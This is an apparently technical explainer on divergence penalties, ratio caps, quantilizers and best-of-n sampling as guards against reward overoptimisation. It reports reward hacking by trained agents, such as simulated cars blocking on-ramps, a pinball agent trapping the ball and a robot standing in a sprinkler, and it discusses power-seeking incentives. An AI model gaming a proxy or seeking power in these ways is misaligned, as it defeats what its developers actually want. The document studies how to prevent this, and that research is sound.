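Total variation measures only how much probability moves. Moving one percentage point to the top-scoring output adds 0.01 to it, whether the base produced that output half the time or almost never. A generator penalised with weight λ therefore gives the best output all the probability from every output scoring more than λ below it. If total variation is instead capped at 0.01, the generator moves one percentage point from the lowest-scoring outputs to the best one.

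*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for agents that make long sequences of decisions. Under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely than under the base policy are those that maximise expected reward. This holds even if the base is perfectly trustworthy. With a limit of 0.01, an agent could behave like the base 99% of the time and pursue the unconstrained optimum the other 1%. If the reward is flawed and its optimum is dangerous, 1% may be far too often.

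Cohen and colleagues consider KL a better safeguard than total variation, because an outcome that is impossible under the base stays impossible under any generator with a finite KL(π‖p₀). KL is also stricter for outcomes that are merely rare, but only by a logarithmic factor.

### How chi-squared limits the proxy's errors

Let e(x) be the proxy score of an output minus its true value. Then

average of |e| under π = average of w × |e| under p₀

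≤ √(average of w² under p₀) × √(average of e² under p₀)

= √((1 + chi-squared) × mean squared error under p₀).

The first line uses the definition of the density ratio w, and the second uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last line holds because w averages 1 under the base, so its square averages 1 + chi-squared. If the proxy's root-mean-square error on the base's outputs is 0.1 points and the chi-squared divergence is 3, the average error on the generator's outputs is at most 0.2 points.

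This is useful because a developer can estimate the mean squared error by having people check a sample of the base's outputs. With that estimate, the bound limits the error on outputs the generator has not produced yet.

No such bound holds for KL in general. Suppose the proxy overrates one reply by 1,000 points and scores all others correctly, and the base gives that reply one time in a million. The mean squared error under the base is then 1. Raising the reply's probability to one in a hundred brings the average error to 10 points, at a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. The chi-squared divergence is about 100, so the chi-squared bound is √101, or about 10.05 points, just above the actual error. If the base instead gave the reply one time in a trillion and the proxy overrated it by a million points, the mean squared error would still be 1, but a KL limit of 0.1 nats would allow an average error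 of about 5,000 points.

KL can limit the average error only if the errors are bounded or have light tails, which a sample of ordinary outputs can't confirm.

Chi-squared also limits rare events much more tightly than KL does. If an event has probability q under the base, a chi-squared budget of K lets that probability rise to at most q + √(K × q × (1 − q)). The table compares this bound with the earlier figures for KL.

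| Budget | Base: 1 in a thousand | Base: 1 in a million | Base: 1 in a billion | Base: 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL of 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Chi-squared of 1 | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.003% | 0.0001% |
| Chi-squared of 100 | 32% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |

By the same inequality, the average of any quantity that depends on the output can change by at most √(chi-squared) times that quantity's standard deviation under the base. For the proxy score, this bound removes most of the trouble with heavy tails. In the earlier power-law example, a generator gained about 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100 million. The base's scores have a standard deviation of 0.87, so limiting chi-squared to 0.01 limits the gain to at most 0.09 points. The bound doesn't help if the scores have infinite variance, as they do when the chance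 of a score above t falls more slowly than 1/t².

### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) use the error bound to repair DPO, which trains a generator directly on people's comparisons of replies. They study the case where the comparisons are fixed in advance, so the developer can't ask people about the new replies the generator starts to produce.

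A small example from the paper shows what can go wrong. The base model gives a safe reply with probability 1/2, each of two rare replies with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons, and a useless reply the rest of the time. The true reward is 0.5 for the safe reply, 1 for one of the rare replies, and 0 for the other rare reply and the useless one. The developer knows that one of the rare replies has a reward of 1, but not which.

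With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare reply appears in the data. The data then fit both possibilities equally well, so training may settle on the wrong one. Under a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05, the optimal generator for this wrong reward gives the worthless rare reply 96% of the time. The average true reward falls to 0.02, from 0.25 under the base. The probability of the safe reply, which was in the data, falls from 50% to 4%. Huang and colleagues connect this to a known oddity of DPO, which often makes both the preferred and the rejected replies in its data less likely.

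With the same wrong reward and the same weight, their chi-squared method gives the worthless reply 0.5% of the time and the safe one 99% of the time. A KL weight of about 0.15 would also have worked fairly well, with an average true reward of 0.47, so the example mainly shows how sensitive the KL penalty is to its weight. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which no KL weight avoids the problem.

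Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) changes one line of DPO's code, replacing the implicit reward λ ln w with λ(w + ln w). It also clips the difference between the two replies' implicit rewards so that one very large ratio can't dominate training.

The new expression is the slope of f for a penalty that adds half the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence. Huang and colleagues include the KL term because, with a pure chi-squared penalty, the model can give a reply zero probability, and the reply's density ratio then no longer determines its reward. The slope of the KL term falls to minus infinity as the ratio approaches zero, which keeps every ratio positive. The KL term can have any positive weight without affecting their guarantee.

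That guarantee compares the trained generator with any other generator π* the developer might have wanted. Let C be the average density ratio under π*, which equals 1 plus its chi-squared divergence from the base. It measures how well the data cover π*, since the compared replies came from the base. With high probability, and up to constant factors,

shortfall in true reward ≤ A√(C/n) + λC + A²/(λn),

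where A depends on the range of the rewards and the number of models the training can choose from. With the best choice of λ, the whole expression is proportional to √(C/n). To do nearly as well as a generator with C = 400 therefore takes 100 times as many comparisons as for one with C = 4. If the developer doesn't know C and sets λ in proportion to 1/√n, the shortfall is proportional to C/√n instead.

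The bound holds for every π* at once, including the base, for which C = 1. With enough data, the trained generator therefore can't be much worse than the base. Comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the largest C among all the generators DPO could have learned, even when the developer only wants to match one that the data cover well.

The proof works because the penalty grows faster than the reward error. If ε is the root-mean-square error of the learned reward under the base, the error on the trained generator's outputs can grow like ε√C, with C now measured for that generator, while the penalty grows like λC. The difference ε√C − λC never exceeds ε²/(4λ), so with ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, reward errors can add at most 0.05 to the generator's objective after the penalty. A KL penalty grows too slowly to give such a bound, because KL is never more than ln C and √C eventually outgrows any multiple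 of ln C.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO is robust to overoptimisation if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the true reward determines those choices, and the model being trained can represent the ideal penalised generator. Under these assumptions, more data bring the learned reward closer to the true one. But if people systematically prefer confident mistakes, χPO will learn to make them. The factor A grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, as it does in other analyses based on the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues also prove that when preferences can be circular, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no method can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the best generator.

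The χPO experiments used a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared each trained model's summaries with a baseline, and the table shows how often the model won, averaged over three runs.

| Penalty weight | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
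| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the standard setting of one pass and a weight of 0.05, the two methods perform too similarly to separate. χPO does better when the developer trains for too long or with too weak a penalty, so its practical benefit is that a badly chosen weight does less damage. Part of this advantage may come from a stronger penalty, since χPO adds a chi-squared term to the KL term at the same weight, and its models did stay closer to the base in KL. At the higher weight, χPO's win rate still fell from 56% to 48% between the second and fourth passes.

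### Proxies that correlate with the true objective

*Correlated Proxies* applies the same kind of bound to agents that act over many steps. It assumes much less about the proxy than Huang and colleagues do, requiring only a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base. In the paper's traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. But cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the drivers on the ramps never finished their commutes.

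The paper's main theorem measures both rewards in standard deviations under the base:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)).

This follows from the error bound. If both rewards are shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base, the proxy minus r times the true reward has variance 1 − r² under the base. The average of this difference can therefore rise by at most √((1 − r²) × chi-squared) under the generator. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

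Suppose r is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1. The last term is then 0.6, so a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. A developer who knows r and can measure the divergence can compute this lower bound without seeing the true reward of any new output. The theorem also suggests penalising the square root of the chi-squared divergence with a weight of √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so the penalty can be weaker when the correlation is stronger.

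However, the guarantee soon disappears as the gain grows. If the proxy scores are normally distributed, a gain of two standard deviations requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 12. With r = 0.8, the last term is then 2.1, which is more than the gain, so the theorem no longer rules out a loss, although the true reward may still have improved. The researchers say that the theorem lets a developer provably avoid reward hacking, strictly defined as falling below the base's true reward, but does not guarantee that any improvement is possible.

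### States visited as well as actions

The divergence in this theorem compares how often the generator and the base visit each combination of state and action (their occupancy measures). The usual penalty in RLHF compares only the actions each would choose in a given state. The two are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but they can differ greatly for an agent that acts repeatedly.

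*Correlated Proxies* simulates diabetes treatment with an agent that gives patients insulin and a proxy that puts too much weight on insulin's price. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base at every step takes actions very close to the base's, but the differences accumulate until the patients' glucose levels are far outside the healthy range. A penalty on states detects this directly, because the base rarely let glucose reach those levels. The paper proves that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a lower limit on the true gain.

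They tested both kinds of penalty in the traffic and glucose environments and three others. The others were a pandemic simulation in which the proxy left out the political damage from restrictions, an RLHF task with a large reward model as the true reward, and a toy garden in which a robot could make every tomato plant look watered by standing in a sprinkler. The table gives the median true reward over five runs with the best penalty weight, and higher is better. The two "states" columns give the better result from penalising states alone or states and actions together.

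| Environment | Base | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, states | Chi-squared, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |
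| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Training without a penalty did worse than the base in every case. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, penalties on actions barely matched the base, while penalties on states clearly beat it. In those two simulations, whether the penalty applied to states or actions mattered more than whether it used KL or chi-squared.

The evidence for chi-squared itself is more mixed. It beat KL easily in the tomato garden and narrowly in traffic and glucose, but KL did better in the pandemic simulation. In RLHF, the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the 0.27 spread between runs with the KL penalty. The best weight for each method was also chosen using the true reward, which a developer normally can't do. Chi-squared worked across a wider range of weights, and this may therefore be more useful than its best scores. Large losses still remained.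 In the pandemic simulation, the best penalised result was −10.24, compared with −2.65 from training directly on the true reward.

### Faster learning of the penalised objective

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, study how many examples a learner needs under different penalties to come within ε of the best possible penalised objective. This objective is the average true reward minus the penalty, and the learner has only a fixed set of scored outputs from the base.

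For a chi-squared penalty, the amount of data needed is proportional to 1/(λε), where ε is the permitted gap. Halving the gap therefore doubles the data, whereas it would quadruple the data if the target were the true reward without a penalty. For KL, the amount also scales with 1/ε, but in the worst cases it is multiplied by the largest density ratio of the optimal generator, which can be as high as exp(1/λ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The chi-squared result needs no such factor and no condition on how well the data cover the optimum. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations and on a task built from images of handwritten digits, where changing the base affected the results less under chi-squared than under KL.

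Coverage appears to stop mattering here because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, a chi-squared penalty is so strong that the optimal generator and the learned one both stay near the base, where there are plenty of data. If λ is 0.1 and the generator the developer wants has a chi-squared divergence of 20, the penalty on it is 2 points. With rewards between 0 and 1, that generator scores worse on the penalised objective than the base does. A learner can therefore come within 0.01 of the penalised optimum and still be far from what the developer wants, which limits what the result implies about safety.

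Wu and colleagues extend the analysis to a learner that keeps collecting new comparisons as it trains. For any f that meets their condition on the slope, the gap to the best penalised objective shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T comparisons, and the sum of these gaps over training grows only with ln T. A constant in the bound depends on f and is 1 for KL, below 1 for chi-squared plus KL, and at least 1 for KL(p₀‖π).

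The constant reflects how strongly an error in the estimated reward changes the generator. With μ fixed, an error of δ changes the logarithm of an output's density ratio w by about δ/λ under KL. Under chi-squared plus KL, the change is smaller by a factor of 1 + 2w, so outputs that have already become much more likely are the least sensitive. Under KL(p₀‖π), the change is w times that under KL, which makes those outputs the most sensitive. Wu and colleagues use this sensitivity to choose which replies to ask people about, more often selecting those whose probabilities would change most if the estimate were wrong.

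The experiments are small simulations with ten possible actions. The mixed penalty gave smaller gaps than KL, but each gap is measured against that penalty's own objective, so the results don't show which generator had the higher true reward. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is one of the candidates the learner considers. If so, enough preference comparisons will remove the proxy's errors. Overoptimisation is most worrying when those errors remain, either because no candidate is right or because people's judgements are mistaken.

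### The costs of a steeper penalty

Chi-squared is much harder to estimate than KL. It equals the average of w − 1 under the generator, and a few huge values of w can account for nearly all of that average. If a reply's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the divergence is about 100, almost all of it from that reply. A developer who samples 100 outputs has a 37% chance of missing the reply and estimating a divergence of about zero. Missing it would lower the KL estimate too, but only by about 0.09 nats.

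Long texts make this worse because their ratios can be very large. A reply with a log-ratio of 20 adds 20 to the sum used to estimate KL, but 485 million to the sum used to estimate chi-squared. χPO avoids estimating the divergence from samples by using only the ratios of replies in its data, and it clips the differences between those replies' rewards. *Correlated Proxies* has to estimate the ratios themselves, because nobody can calculate how often an agent visits each state. It trains a second network to tell the generator's states from the base's, and uses that network's output as an estimate of the log-ratio. The penalty depends on the exponential of this estimate, so an error of 1 in the log-ratio changes the ratio by a factor of 2.7.

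Chi-squared also penalises large improvements heavily. With normally distributed scores, a gain of two standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least 2 nats and a chi-squared divergence of at least about 12. For a gain of four, the minimums are 8 nats and about 9,000.

The penalty is the same whether a change helps or harms. Suppose the base model answers a hard question correctly once in a thousand attempts, and training raises this to one in two. The chi-squared divergence is about 249, more than twice the divergence when the dangerous reply went from one in a million to one in a hundred. A budget of 1 would limit the dangerous reply to 0.1%, but it would also limit the correct answer to 3.3%. If the base model already answered correctly 10% of the time, reaching one in two would take a divergence of only 1.8.

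## Hard caps on the density ratio

A chi-squared penalty discourages large density ratios but sets no fixed maximum. If one output scores high enough, the optimal generator still makes it thousands of times as likely as under the base. A ratio cap prevents this. The developer picks a number q between 0 and 1, then maximises the average proxy score while keeping every output at most 1/q times as likely as under the base. With q = 0.01, the limit is a factor of 100.

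### The best generator under a cap

The generator's average score equals the average of w(x) × s(x) under the base. The ratios w(x) must lie between 0 and 1/q and average 1 under the base. If one output is below the cap while a lower-scoring output still has some probability, moving a little probability from the lower-scoring output to the higher-scoring one would raise the average score, so the generator isn't optimal. The optimal generator therefore gives a ratio of 1/q to every output above some threshold score and zero probability to every output below it. Outputs exactly at the threshold get whatever probability remains.

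Since the ratios average 1, the outputs the sampler keeps make up a fraction q of the base distribution. In 2016, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed sampling from this top fraction and called the sampler a quantilizer. With q = 0.1, it draws at random from the best tenth of the base's outputs. With q = 1, it samples from the whole base distribution, and as q falls towards zero, it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring output the base can produce.

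In the earlier example with three replies, a cap of 4 raises the probability of the confident reply (score 1) from 0.1 to 0.4. The hedged reply (score 0.5) gets the remaining 0.6, and the plain reply (score 0) gets none.

The density ratio grows exponentially with the score under a KL penalty and linearly under a chi-squared penalty. Under a cap, it jumps from 0 to 1/q at the threshold and stays there, so only the ranking of outputs matters. An exploit that scores a million points gets the same ratio as a reply that barely clears the threshold. Zhang and colleagues raised proxy scores to high powers to create heavy tails. This preserved the ranking, so it would not have affected a quantilizer.

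The table shows how much score a cap allows when the base's scores are normally distributed. A quantilizer's KL divergence is then ln(1/q), because all its outputs have the same density ratio, 1/q.

| Cap | Gain in average score (standard deviations) | KL divergence (nats) | Largest gain possible at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.75 | 2.3 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.67 | 4.6 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.37 | 6.9 | 3.72 |
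| 1 million | 4.95 | 13.8 | 5.26 |

The quantilizer achieves 82% to 94% of the largest gain possible at the same divergence, so a cap lowers the score fairly little in this case.

### The guarantee

Let c(x) be the hidden cost of an output, meaning its proxy score minus its true value, and suppose that it is never negative. The proxy may then overrate outputs but never underrates them. Under a cap,

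average of c under π = average of w × c under p₀ ≤ (1/q) × average of c under p₀.

The inequality holds because every ratio is at most 1/q and no cost is negative. It needs no assumption about tails or about how the cost relates to the true value, and it applies to every generator that satisfies the cap. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the examples of q = 0.1, where the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base, and q = 0.01, where it is at most 100 times.

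The chi-squared bound also requires the mean squared error under the base, which may be infinite. The cap's bound requires only the average loss, but this can be hard to measure too. If one output in a million loses a million points, the average loss is 1 point, yet a developer who checks 10,000 outputs has a 99% chance of seeing no loss.

A fixed multiple also gives little protection if the base is already risky. Under a cap of 100, an accident that the base causes once in ten million outputs can happen at most once in 100,000, but one that it causes once in a thousand can happen up to once in ten.

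### Why no other generator guarantees more

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in a worst-case sense. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the theorem for a finite set of outputs. In the simplest case, the designer knows only that hidden costs are never negative and average at most k under the base. The aim is to find the generator with the highest true value in the worst case.

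If the average hidden cost is k under the base, it can be as high as R × k under a generator whose largest density ratio is R. This happens when the output with that ratio carries the entire hidden cost. A quantilizer with q = 1/R also has an average hidden cost of at most R × k, and no other generator with ratios up to R has a higher proxy score, so the quantilizer guarantees at least as much true value. If a generator ever produces an output that the base never does, its hidden cost has no limit, because the base's average doesn't depend on the cost of that output.

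The designer still has to choose q. A smaller q raises the proxy score but also raises k/q, the largest possible hidden cost, so the best q maximises the proxy score minus k/q. If k is large enough, any departure from the base raises k/q by more than it raises the proxy score, and the best quantilizer is the base itself.

For continuous outputs, such as the steering angle of a car, the theorem gives no guarantee for a system that always picks one exact value, because the base gives every exact value zero probability. Carey points out that this includes systems that choose a single action by maximising a weighted sum of the score and closeness to human behaviour.

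This is a worst-case result. If the hidden costs are not concentrated on the outputs the generator favours most, another generator may well achieve more true value.

### When the proxy can underrate outputs

Carey asks what happens when the hidden value of an output, its true value minus its proxy score, can be positive. Suppose that it never exceeds some limit C and that it averages at least −k under the base. C minus the hidden value is then a cost that is never negative and averages at most k + C. Applying the guarantee to this cost gives

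average hidden value under the quantilizer ≥ −k/q − (1/q − 1) × C.

The new term can be large. If half of the base's outputs have a hidden value of +1 and the other half −1, the average is zero and k can be zero. But a quantilizer with q = 0.5 may keep only the harmful half, which lowers the average hidden value to −1 because the benefits that offset the harms in the base are gone. MIRI's announcement lists this among the method's weaknesses, saying that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

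If hidden value has no upper limit, the guarantee fails for any q below 1. Any generator other than the base makes some output more likely and another less likely. The first output may have a huge hidden cost, which is balanced under the base by a huge hidden benefit from the second. The generator's possible loss then has no limit, so only exact imitation of the base has a guarantee.

Carey also considers hidden value with a lower limit but no upper one. In that case the best guarantee comes either from maximising the proxy or from imitating the base, and nothing in between does better. (Carey's theorem claims that no strategy can guarantee more than either of these. That is too strong, because each guarantees its own value, but the proof does show that none can beat the better of the two.)

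### Carey's three experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three modified video games and control tasks, with recorded human play as the base distribution. Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to copy people's actions, using only the episodes in the top fraction q by proxy score. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that copied all the episodes and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

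In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley and reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. The reinforcement learning agent stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward, but the proxy measures how far it leans forward. The agent leaned forward and fell over. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game score, and the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely. The true reward is the score minus a penalty for trapping the ball this way.

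In all three tasks, quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the reinforcement learning agents that maximised the proxy. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation, but those with larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" therefore holds across all three tasks only for the reinforcement learning baselines.

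The results also did not match the theory. The guarantee applies only in Video Pinball, because hidden value has no upper limit in the other tasks, yet quantilizers did best in Hopper. Carey suggests that such gaps may arise because the quantilizers had only a sample from the base, and because the trained networks only approximated the ideal quantilizer. The samples were small, with 3,835 recorded episodes for Hopper, 901 for Mountain Car and 380 for Video Pinball, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 had about 38, 9 and 4 episodes to copy. A network that copies actions imperfectly can also produce whole episodes that people would almost never play, and the guarantee does not cover those.

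### Three generators with the same proxy score

A small example lets us compare the three limits exactly. The base produces an ordinary output with probability 0.899, a good one with probability 0.1 and an exploit with probability 0.001. Their proxy scores are 0, 1 and 5, and their true values are 0, 1 and −10. The base's average true value is 0.09. The proxy overstates the true value only for the exploit, by 15 points, so the average overstatement under the base is 0.015.

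A KL penalty with λ = 1 raises the average proxy score from 0.105 to 0.769. A chi-squared penalty with λ of about 0.086 reaches the same score, as does a cap of 7.3 on the density ratio.

| | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty | Ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of ordinary output | 0.681 | 0.349 | 0.261 |
| Probability of good output | 0.206 | 0.621 | 0.732 |
| Probability of exploit | 0.112 | 0.029 | 0.007 |
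| Density ratio of exploit | 112 | 29 | 7.3 |
| Average proxy score | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| Average true value | −0.92 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.49 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 12.6 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| What the guarantee requires about hidden cost under the base | its average and its maximum | its average and standard deviation | its average |
| Largest average hidden cost allowed | 1.89 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
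| Lowest true value guaranteed | −1.12 | −0.18 | 0.66 |

The KL-penalised generator gets most of its gain from the exploit, and its true value falls far below the base's. The capped generator gets most of its gain from the good output. Yet the KL-penalised generator has the lowest KL divergence of the three, because the penalty minimises KL divergence for a given score. A developer who chose the generator with the lowest KL divergence would therefore pick the worst of the three.

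The last two rows take each generator's own divergence or largest density ratio as the limit and show the worst outcome that limit allows. For the cap, this worst outcome equals the actual result because the exploit's ratio is already at the cap. If a developer knew only the average harm, a KL bound would not limit the outcome at all, because the harm might come from an even rarer and more damaging output.

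The order is the same when each method uses its best setting. The highest true value at any weight is about 0.093 for KL, barely above the base, and 0.48 for chi-squared. The best cap, 9.9, gives 0.89. But a loose cap also fails. At a cap of 100 the true value is −0.10, below the base's, and at 1,000 the generator produces only the exploit.

This example favours caps because the rare output with the top score is harmful. If that output's true value were +10 instead of −10, the same three generators would have average true values of 1.33, 0.92 and 0.81, and the KL penalty would do best.

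### Rare outputs worth having

Like a chi-squared penalty, a cap limits a rare discovery just as tightly as a rare exploit. If the base model proves a difficult theorem once in a million attempts, a cap of 100 limits the success rate to at most one in ten thousand, however accurately the proxy scores proofs. A KL budget of about 6.2 nats allows a success rate of one half. A cap would have to be 500,000 to allow the same rate, and would then also let hidden harm grow up to 500,000-fold.

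This matters less when someone can check the outputs. The base needs about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one correct proof, and the capped generator needs about 7,000. But keeping only the proof that passes the check is another round of selection, and it raises the final output's density ratio far above the cap. The guarantee no longer covers that output, so its safety depends on the checker.

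Choosing the cap is difficult too, because the best q depends on the average hidden cost under the base, which the developer may be unable to see. *MONA* (2025) points out that the right strength for a KL penalty is similarly hard to judge when overseers can't detect reward hacking as it happens.

### Caps on steps and caps on whole outputs

A cap on the density ratio of each token or action is easier to enforce than a cap on the whole output. But the ratios multiply across steps, so a cap of 2 at each of 20 steps allows the whole sequence to become up to 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely.

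A cap on each step sometimes restricts nothing. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices between two options, and the base picks each option with equal probability. A cap of 2 lets the agent pick either option with certainty at every step. It can therefore produce any particular sequence every time, while the base would produce it about once in a million attempts. If that sequence unlocks a safe, the hidden cost can grow a millionfold.

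A cap on each step is enough if the hidden cost is a sum of costs that each depend only on the choice at one step. For example, if each bad choice wastes one dollar, a cap of 2 can at most double the expected waste. A per-step cap may not be enough if the cost depends on the combination of choices, and a designer often can't rule that out.

The stricter cap also lowers the proxy score. In a simple example, the base picks two numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the proxy score is their sum. A quantilizer that takes the top 2% of pairs keeps those with a sum of at least 1.8. It scores 1.87 on average and makes no pair more than 50 times as likely as it is under the base. Taking the top 2% for each number separately raises the average score to 1.98 but makes some pairs 2,500 times as likely.

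A tight cap on each token's density ratio can limit the ratio for the whole output. If a 500-token text may become at most 100 times as likely, each token may become at most about 1.009 times as likely. Most of the allowance would go unused, since a reply often depends on a few decisive words.

An exact quantilizer distributes the allowance unevenly. At each position, it sets

new probability of a token = base probability × (chance of finishing in the top fraction with this token) / (chance before choosing it).

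Both chances assume that the base writes the rest of the text. If q = 0.01, the chance starts at 1%. One word might raise it to 4%, the next to 20%, and a third to 100%. The density ratios of these words are 4, 5 and 5, and their product is 100. For any text in the top fraction, the intermediate chances cancel in the product and leave exactly 1/q.

These chances are hard to estimate, because doing so would require many trial completions at every position or a second model that predicts them well. Drawing complete outputs from the base and accepting those above the threshold is simpler, but it takes 1/q draws on average for each accepted output, so a cap of a million would need an average of a million drafts per reply. Developers can approximate a quantilizer with best-of-n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the chance of finding a rare exploit then depends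 on its base probability and the number of draws.

Developers also have to decide what counts as a whole output. If a system holds a thousand conversations and its hidden cost depends on all of them together, a cap on each conversation has the same weakness as a cap on each step. According to MIRI's announcement, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Quantilizing the whole series would restore the guarantee, but the developer would need to rank series of conversations and know how likely each series is under the base.

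A compromise for agents is to cap how often the agent visits each situation, relative to the base. This is enough if the hidden cost is a sum over the situations the agent encounters. The proof is the same as before, with visit frequencies in place of output probabilities. When there are finitely many situations and the developer knows how actions lead from one to another, finding the best agent under this cap is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

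### Is a quantilizer just a maximiser with a short message?

One objection is that a quantilizer is practically the same as a perfect maximiser that may send only log₂(1/q) bits. If the cap 1/q is a million, this is about 20 bits, which is enough to pick out any one of a million options. If those options are random draws from the base distribution, one of them probably lies in the top millionth by proxy score. A maximiser can therefore score as well as the quantilizer with 20 bits, give or take a few.

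The argument also works in reverse if each strategy's base probability halves with every extra bit in its description. A strategy that takes 20 bits to describe then has a base probability of about one in a million, so a quantilizer with a cap of around a million can match the best 20-bit strategy. People who doubt that limiting an AI's messages would make it safe conclude that quantilizers aren't safe either.

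The equivalence holds for proxy scores but not for the hidden costs that the guarantee covers. Suppose a harmful plan takes 20 bits to describe and has the highest proxy score, but people would attempt it only once in a trillion decisions. A maximiser with 20 bits picks it every time. A quantilizer whose base distribution is human decisions, with the density ratio capped at a million, picks it at most once in a million decisions. The reverse argument fails here because the base distribution does not favour plans merely for being short.

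The objection is correct if the base does favour short descriptions, as a random choice among computer programs would. Such a base might produce the harmful plan once in a million draws, and the cap would allow it every time. The objection also shows how strong selection is, because 20 bits corresponds to a millionfold increase in possible harm, whereas a cap of 100 corresponds to 6.6 bits.

### Incentives to seek power

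Another objection is that quantilizers still tend to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a theorem about many kinds of decision-makers, including quantilizers. In their Pac-Man example, the player can die at once or survive and later reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign three different utilities to these outcomes. A maximiser chooses death in two of them and survival in four.

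If one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, then at least n times as many rearrangements of an objective favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Gaining power usually makes more outcomes possible, so most rearrangements favour gaining it. Turner and Tadepalli show that this also holds for agents that don't maximise perfectly, including quantilizers and agents that accept any outcome above a threshold.

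However, the proof for quantilizers assumes that the base distribution is uniform over the available outcomes, and an agent that samples from such a base already seeks power. If 99% of the reachable outcomes require the agent to gain control of something first, it will seek that control 99% of the time. Choosing actions at random is very different, and in Pac-Man it usually ends in an early death. Quantilizers were proposed with a base that resembles human behaviour, in which extreme bids for power are rare, and the theorem does not cover that case.

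The objection still partly applies when the base is human-like. If seeking power helps to achieve the objective, power-seeking plans rank near the top, and the quantilizer raises their probability as far as the cap allows. Suppose they make up one in a million of the base's plans. A cap of 100 limits their probability to one in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one such plan could then be as high as 63%, compared with 1% under the base. If the effects of a single successful power-seeking plan would be irreversible, the developer needs a tighter cap or far fewer decisions.

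A system with a modest goal might also achieve it by building a maximiser, and an agent that accepts anything above a threshold has no reason to avoid this. According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid it if handing decisions to a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution. The cap then limits how often the quantilizer hands over decisions, even if the maximiser would get the highest proxy score. But the cap applies only to the decision to hand over control, and a single such decision puts an uncapped system in charge.

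## Choosing the best of n samples

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n draws from the base distribution, steers a generator without training it. The procedure also limits the density ratio without an explicit constraint.

### The density ratio of the winner

Let F(s) be the fraction of the base's outputs that score at most s, and suppose that scores are continuous, so ties never occur. An output x wins if it is one of the n draws and the other n − 1 all score lower, which they do with probability F(s(x))ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n draws could be the winner, so

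w(x) = n × F(s(x))ⁿ⁻¹.

With n = 16, an output at the 99th percentile of scores becomes 13.8 times as likely, and one at the 90th percentile 3.3 times. Outputs below about the 83rd percentile become less likely. The ratio of new to original probability approaches 16 for the highest scores and never exceeds it.

This cap also holds for discrete outputs and for any scoring rule, because the selected output must be one of the n draws, and an output x appears among them with probability at most n × p₀(x). Best-of-16 therefore multiplies the average hidden cost by at most 16, the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/16.

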